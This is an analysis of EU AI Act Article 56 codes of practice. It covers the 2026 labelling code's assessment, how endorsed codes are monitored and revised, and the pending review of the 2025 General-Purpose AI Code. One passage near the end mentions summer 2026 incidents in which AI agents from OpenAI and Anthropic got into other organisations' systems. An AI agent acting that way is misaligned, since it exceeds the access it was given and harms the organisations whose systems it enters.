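The original Article 56(6) was an awkward fit because it called for an assessment of whether codes covered Articles 53 and 55, and this code was about Article 50. The original Article 50(7) let the Commission approve labelling codes by implementing act, but did not expressly provide for an assessment by the Board. That paragraph never applied, because the amendment replaced it before Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026. The Commission and the Board repeated what they had done in 2025 and relied on the new law to fix the legal basis a few weeks later.

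The Commission issued its Opinion on 8 July, and the Board followed on 9 July. This order wouldn't work under the new rules, because the Commission must receive the Board's opinion before it can take utmost account of it. Nobody is likely to object, since the two agreed and the Board had discussed the final text in June.

The Commission found that the code "adequately covers" Article 50(2), (4) and (5), according to *EC unveils final Code of Practice on AI-generated content*, a notice from the European Outdoor Group, a trade association. The Commission had used the same wording in 2025 for Articles 53 and 55. The notice also reports that the Board pointed to the code's eight commitments for providers and deployers.

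The European Commission's summaries of the two results differ slightly, describing the 2025 Code as a tool to "demonstrate" compliance and the second code as a tool to "ensure" it. Under the amended Article 50(7), the test is also whether following a code is adequate "to ensure compliance", which is more demanding than a test of coverage. The assessors may already have had the new wording in mind, but one sentence on a website is weak evidence of that.

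Member states had more opportunity to take part the second time. Besides contributing through the Board, they could question the experts chairing the working groups when those experts presented the second draft on 20 March 2026. Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* also lists member states among the participants in the drafting.

The formal decision was about as hard to trace as in 2025. The Board had no listed meeting between 11 June and 17 September, so members must again have decided in writing or at an unlisted meeting. The Commission's page has no vote count for either code.

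### How an endorsed code is monitored and revised

Under Article 56(5), signatories are supposed to report regularly to the AI Office. The Board shares the duty to monitor signatories but has to get its information from the Commission. The 2025 Code contains no performance indicators, so there is no agreed standard for the reports.

Paragraph 6 mentions monitoring twice, as the original did. Under the first sentence, the Commission and the Board monitor how far "the participants" achieve a code's objectives. Under the second, the Commission monitors whether the objectives are achieved, taking account of the Board's opinion. The most sensible reading is that the first is about the companies and the second is about the code itself. For example, all signatories might keep their commitment to report serious incidents by the deadlines, but the code would still not be working if the reports were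 too vague to help anyone prevent the next incident.

Article 56 sets no interval for any of this. It requires the Commission to publish its assessment of a code's adequacy, but not the monitoring findings.

Paragraph 8, which covers revision, has no rule on who drafts the changes. The AI Office could recruit independent experts again, or work out a shorter update with the signatories and consult everyone else afterwards.

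Article 56 also does not specify whether a revised code needs a new assessment. The best answer is that it does whenever the commitments change. The Commission has to assess whether "the codes of practice" cover the obligations, and it cannot have assessed wording that did not exist at the time. Under Recital 41, the right to rely on a code also depends on the code having been assessed. A new definition of pirate sites would therefore need an assessment, though a new web address for the list of those sites would hardly need one.

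A revised Code would go through the amended procedure, under which the Board would only give an opinion. This disadvantages Belgium and any other government that accepted the first version in the hope of an early revision.

The old version's status would be less clear. A signatory that disliked the revision could refuse to sign it and argue that it was still following a code the Commission had found adequate. The Commission could prevent this argument by stating in its new assessment when the old assessment stops applying.

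### Where the review of the 2025 Code stands

The Board met six times between the endorsement and early December 2026: on 24 October and 4 December 2025, and on 20 March, 11 June, 17 September and 18 November 2026. The European Commission's report on the March meeting covers the labelling code, the Omnibus negotiations, regulatory sandboxes and three papers from a sub-group, but mentions no review of the General-Purpose AI Code.

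The last two meetings took place after the summer 2026 incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' systems. Those meetings would have been a natural time to ask whether the Safety and Security chapter needed changes. If members did ask, it had not led to a new assessment by early December.

The Code is due for an update by the summer of 2027. The labelling code took about nine months from the call for participants to the final text, and its assessment took another month. At that pace, a full redraft of the General-Purpose AI Code would have had to start by about October 2026 to be assessed on time. A narrower update, such as one limited to incident reporting, could start later.

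Staffing may also cause delays. The amendment made the AI Office the sole supervisor of many AI systems that companies build on their own models, and of AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. In its proposal, the Commission estimated that the new tasks in the package would need 53 full-time posts, 15 of which it could fill by moving existing staff.
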